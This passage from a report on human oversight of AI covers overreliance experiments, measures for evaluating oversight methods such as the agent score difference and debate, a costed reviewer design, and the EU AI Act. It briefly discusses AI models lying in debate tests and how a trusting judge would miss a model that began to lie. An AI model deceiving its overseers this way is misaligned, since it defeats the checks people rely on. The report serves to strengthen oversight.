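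When a larger group of workers saw the quotations and voted, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. But workers from the earlier experiments could take part again, so some of the gain may have come from practice. In a later round, the combined system reached 90.3% with experienced workers who had no help and 90.5% with experienced workers who saw the quotations. Seeing everything, including the AI's verdicts and confidence, made these workers less accurate on the difficult sentences (70.0%, down from 74.1%). Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which may have inflated the results.

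Some workers could also earn a bonus equal to an hour's pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. Among workers without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant. It didn't reduce overreliance among workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. The published regression implies that these workers were right on only about 40% of the sentences the AI got wrong. Removing the AI's verdict from the screen protected workers from overreliance better than the bonus did.

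### Why combinations often do worse than the AI alone

The gains at Google DeepMind are unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

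How well people and AI did together depended heavily on which was more accurate alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were more accurate, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

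Recchia and colleagues note that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. But it reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later analysis of generative AI that used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. In the minority of results that reported how the AI performed alone, people and AI together performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Dividing a task between people and AI was associated with better results, though these comparisons can't show that the division caused the improvement.

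One way to divide the work is to send people only the cases where the AI is uncertain, since they may be the better judges of those, as they were in a study at Google DeepMind. However, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit on a broader set of questions. The AI alone scored 68.9% and the best human-AI combination scored 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in this study.

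People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so using the human answer on exactly those questions could have raised accuracy by that many percentage points over the AI alone. But the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. On tests of detecting deception, its confidence predicted whether its answers were right no better than chance. This is a serious weakness for oversight, because deception is one of the things developers most want people to catch.

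### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

To measure how much a person relies on an AI, researchers often record the person's judgment before showing them the AI's. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants make a prediction and rate their confidence, read the AI's prediction and explanation, and then predict again.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether the procedure also improves the final decision. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to do one of three things to see them: answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

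| Found the right ingredient | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI's suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Answer first, wait or click | 57% | 27% |

The delays that Buçinca and colleagues tested more than tripled accuracy on the meals the AI got wrong, but made no significant difference to overall accuracy. The three kinds of delay did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. Participants also found the versions with delays more complex to use.

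Even with a delay, people who had the AI did much worse where it was wrong than people who had no AI. Many of them must have ended up with a wrong ingredient when they would have found the right one on their own. A company that asks for a first judgment should keep it, because the final answer may no longer be independent of the AI.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested withholding the AI's recommendation. They asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, while others received only tools for exploring the evidence. Overall accuracy was about the same, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. People with only the tools needed about as much evidence as people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared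 with 28.9 for people given a recommendation alone. Knowing more about this kind of puzzle helped people tell true themes from false ones but didn't prevent recommendations from reducing the evidence they needed.

### How to test an oversight method

A company can start by measuring how accurate its reviewers are on cases the AI gets wrong. This needs a lot of data when the AI is rarely wrong. With 100 wrong answers, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, and a 99% accurate AI would have to answer about 10,000 questions to produce that many. Planted errors can add to the total if they resemble real ones. On yes/no questions, a reviewer can also get a perfect score on this measure by rejecting every answer the AI gives.

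The company should therefore also compare final accuracy with the accuracy of simply deferring to the AI. The reviewer with expertise in part of the field is only 0.6 percentage points more accurate than deference, so the company would need about 3,000 questions with known answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

A judge can be highly accurate without providing any oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical method called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Because current models usually choose the right answer, OpenTrust would score better than many methods that make a weak judge think, but the judge would also believe the AI if it began to lie.

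They propose to measure how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Their agent score difference is

ASD = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

p_true is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the AI argues for it, and p_false is the probability she gives to the false answer after the AI argues for that one. They needn't add up to one, because they come from different conversations. If she believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of p_true and p_false is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero, however accurate the AI is.

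The measure doesn't depend on how often today's models tell the truth, so it is useful for judging methods meant for future models. It can also show that a conversation reduces what a model gains by telling the truth. In Schoenegger and colleagues' quiz, 82.4% of answers were right when Claude argued for the truth, and 44.9% were wrong when it argued for a falsehood. Treating these shares as probabilities gives a score difference of about 0.61. If people had ignored Claude and answered as accurately as those who worked alone (70.2%), the difference would have been 0.86, so Claude would have had more to gain from telling the truth. (This is an original calculation.)

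Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small test with 100 school mathematics problems and an AI judge. Debate scored best, while consultancy scored worse than a judge who ignored the AI. The models in the test lied when instructed to, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might lie more skilfully.

### One design worked through

Suppose a company wants the reviewer who knows part of the field well to help oversee an AI that is 95% accurate. The design below is this report's own and uses the invented costs from earlier sections: 50 cents for her to work out an answer and $5 for a specialist who is always right.

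1. The reviewer sees the question and the source material, but not the AI's answer, and states how likely each possible answer is.
2. She then sees the AI's evidence and answer, and states her probabilities again. The company keeps both sets.
3. If either set gives a strong enough reason for doubt, the company holds the AI's answer until the specialist has settled the case.
4. Her pay depends on her probabilities in cases where the company knows the right answer.

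**Blind first judgment.** Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that judging a case before seeing the AI's answer may help her resist its mistakes, but the stronger reason to do it is that the company gets a judgment the AI hasn't influenced. Judging every case costs $500 per thousand, but a sample is enough if the company only wants a warning that the AI has become worse. A sample of 200 questions, which costs $100, would reveal the fall to 60% accuracy described in the first section. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% would take about 5,000 questions, because her rate of disagreement with the AI would rise only from 32% to 34%. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of monitoring systemic oversight, to distinguish it from correcting individual outputs.

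If the reviewer gives probabilities instead of votes, the specialist can use them to decide which of the reviewer's roughly 320 disputes per thousand questions to settle first. Starting with the 14 on familiar questions would turn up about ten errors, whereas 14 picked at random would contain one or two. The experiments with scoring rules suggest that the payment formula should not appear on screen. The main drawbacks are an hour or two of calibration training and the risk that the reviewer is overconfident.

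The company should base her pay on audited and planted cases. It can score her first judgment on any question with a known answer, because she hasn't seen the AI's answer and can't copy it. If the company audits one case in twenty, the quadratic rule makes her effort worthwhile at a scale of $250 per audited case, compared with about $6,000 if she could see the AI's answer. Scoring her second judgment requires planted errors mixed with answers known to be right, as described earlier. The audits cost about $250 per thousand questions. The evidence that pay improves judgment is weak, so the company should use pay to support the blind judgment rather than replace it.

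To protect the reviewer's right to disagree, the company promises that she won't suffer for sending cases to the specialist, and it doesn't judge her diligence by how often she overrides the AI. In Almog's experiment, freelancers used good advice less when an employer could see how often they relied on it. In Parrish and colleagues' experiment, judges abstained more after receiving both a new bonus and a reassurance. These results make it plausible that protection helps, but neither experiment tested it alone.

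Protecting people who object also shouldn't mean that every objection takes effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. More detailed displays changed how often people followed the AI but didn't help them distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Under the design above, a mistaken objection costs $5 and causes a delay instead of producing a wrong final answer.

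If the specialist settles all 320 disputes, the design costs about $2,350 per thousand questions and catches 35 of the 50 errors, or about $67 for each error caught. A company that loses less than that from an undetected error should use the reviewer only for sampling. A company that faces much larger losses should also look for errors that the reviewer and the AI share, since her disagreements with the AI can't reveal them. The parts of the design come from separate experiments, so combining them may not produce the sum of their benefits.

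### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or reverse it.

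Awareness alone is a weak safeguard. In the hiring experiment described earlier, a warning made people look at more information but did not improve their choices. The right to override an AI is also of little use to someone who lacks the time or freedom to exercise it.

For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, the Act generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If their errors correlate at 0.8, two checkers are equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones. Two people who both start from the system's proposed match may therefore add little more than one would, even if they never speak.

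These obligations do not yet apply. Lawmakers originally set August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that this law changed the timetable for the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The obligations will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

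Data Protection Report (2026) notes that the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to specify how providers can comply. Once the EU publishes the standards in its Official Journal, providers who follow them will be presumed to meet the corresponding obligations. A standard would test whether oversight works if it required providers to measure how many of the AI's errors overseers catch and how many of its right answers they reject, but not if it required only a warning about automation bias.
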